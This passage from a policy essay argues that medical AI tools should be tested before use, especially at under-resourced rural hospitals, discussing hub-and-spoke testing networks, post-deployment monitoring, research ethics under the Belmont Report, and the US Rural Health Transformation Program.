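| 2% to 8% | 200 | The rule can't help |
| 2% to 14% | 80 | At least 75% |
| 6% to 18% | −80 | Any share |

The testing rule mostly deprives patients of its benefits when a tool is probably good, but it helps when a tool probably does net harm, even if nobody can comply, because it keeps the tool out of use. A single testing requirement for all medical AI would therefore be a mistake. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* similarly recommends, from the clinical side, that the amount of testing depend on how widely a hospital will use a model and what harm its errors could do.

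The objection is also weaker when testing costs the hospital less. Gulamali and colleagues propose a "hub-and-spoke" network, in which large hospitals, universities and companies (the hubs) help small hospitals and clinics (the spokes) choose, test and monitor tools. Each spoke would keep its own small team, including a clinician and someone who can get data out of the record system. Brown and Davis also suggest partnerships between academic hospitals and rural communities.

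The US government has helped small medical practices adopt technology before. From 2010, it funded regional centres that helped them install electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted at least part of such a system, compared with 58% of the others. The practices that signed up were probably keener to begin with, so the centres' help probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Installing a record system is also a different task from finding out whether a model is accurate.

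A pilot for AI began in 2024 with four community health centres and a community hospital, but Gulamali and colleagues had no results to report in October 2025. Several of them work for large hospitals, law firms or Epic, which could be paid to act as hubs. Hubs are still a promising idea because they could test one tool for many similar hospitals and spread the cost. But they would have to measure *m* at the small hospitals, because hub staff may be much better at catching errors.

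### Watching tools after release

Some errors appear only after a tool is in use, when staff get tired of alerts or the developer changes the model. Angus and colleagues want a nationally representative group of hospitals to regularly share data on which tools they use and what happens to patients. They compare this arrangement to Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety. The hospitals could also introduce tools in batches, in random order, to measure the tools' effects.

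But monitoring detects a problem only after patients have been exposed to it. According to Angus and colleagues, most current monitoring standards cover safety and procedure but not whether patients do better. And if only well-staffed hospitals join the network, it will leave out the places where errors are least likely to be caught. Monitoring therefore works well alongside testing beforehand, especially in silent mode, but is a poor substitute for it where *e* is very uncertain and nobody checks the advice.

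### Who takes the risk of a test

If researchers follow the arithmetic and run more tests at poor hospitals, they also ask poor patients to take more of the risk. The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, sets out the principles behind American rules on research with people. Its principle of justice implies that those who bear the risks of research should share in its benefits. Under this principle, researchers shouldn't pick people because they are poor or easy to recruit, then develop a treatment that only richer people can get. The commission cited as an example the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men in rural Alabama untreated for syphilis long after an effective treatment was available.

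By this standard, a trial at a rural hospital would be unfair if the hospital couldn't afford the tool afterwards. A fair agreement might guarantee the hospital an affordable price if the tool works, and a repair or refund if it doesn't. The decision calculation supports the same conclusion, because a test is worth almost nothing to a hospital that can't act on the result.

But the principle doesn't justify keeping tests out of poor hospitals. If a vendor tests its tool at teaching hospitals and then sells it to rural clinics, the first rural patients face much the same uncertainty as they would in a trial, but nobody records what happens to them. Silent testing avoids most of this dilemma because the tool's predictions can't influence treatment, which leaves mainly a risk to privacy.

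Hospitals disagree on whether these ethical rules apply. Angus and colleagues explain that some treat evaluating a new AI tool as quality improvement, which doesn't need approval from an ethics board, while others treat it as research, which does. The patient's risk is the same either way. However, requiring full ethical review for every small accuracy check would add to the burden on the hospitals least able to test, so it makes sense to reserve full review for tests that affect care.

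### The $50 billion rural programme

The US is about to face these choices on a large scale. Its Rural Health Transformation Program will give states $50 billion over five years, and many states are using part of the money to expand AI, according to *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution* (Zionts and Tahir, 2026). Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care". Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare and Medicaid, has said AI avatars are the best way to help some communities get mental health care.

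The 2025 law that created the programme lists AI among the technologies that states may help rural hospitals adopt. It doesn't require states to test a tool's accuracy at those hospitals first. Zionts and Tahir write that it is unclear how well states will track and share the results, and that several reports have found little evidence that AI improves rural patients' health or access to care.

Supporters say rural hospitals already benefit from AI. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital in Valentine, Nebraska, says it is saving clinicians time and reducing burnout. Some patients are wary, including Tara Haffner, interviewed in Hot Springs, South Dakota, who worries about mistakes and wants her care to stay between her and her doctor. *AI use is growing in healthcare* (Taylor, 2026) describes a middle position held by an Oklahoma researcher who found that rural hospitals were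 slow to adopt AI. The researcher wants investment in places that can't afford to evaluate AI and introduce it safely.

Haffner's worry and Mues's experience may concern very different tools. When software drafts a note, a doctor still checks and corrects it. If an AI nurse advised patients without supervision, *m* would be close to 1. With *b* at 5%, the tool would then do net harm once *e* exceeded 5%, instead of 10% as in group B. But *b* could be much higher for patients who would otherwise see nobody. Both numbers are very uncertain, so there is more reason to spend the testing budget on these tools than on note-writing software.

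The programme also gives hospitals money to adopt a tool that passes, which removes the main reason a test in group C might be worthless. Testing needn't take much of that money. One per cent of the programme's funding would be $500 million, about 30 times what the federal government spent over five years on its telehealth centres of excellence, which helped rural and underserved clinics offer remote care. States could use the $500 million to test each tool silently at a few typical rural hospitals, then introduce it at the rest in random order. Few states could install a tool everywhere at once, so some hospitals would have to wait anyway.
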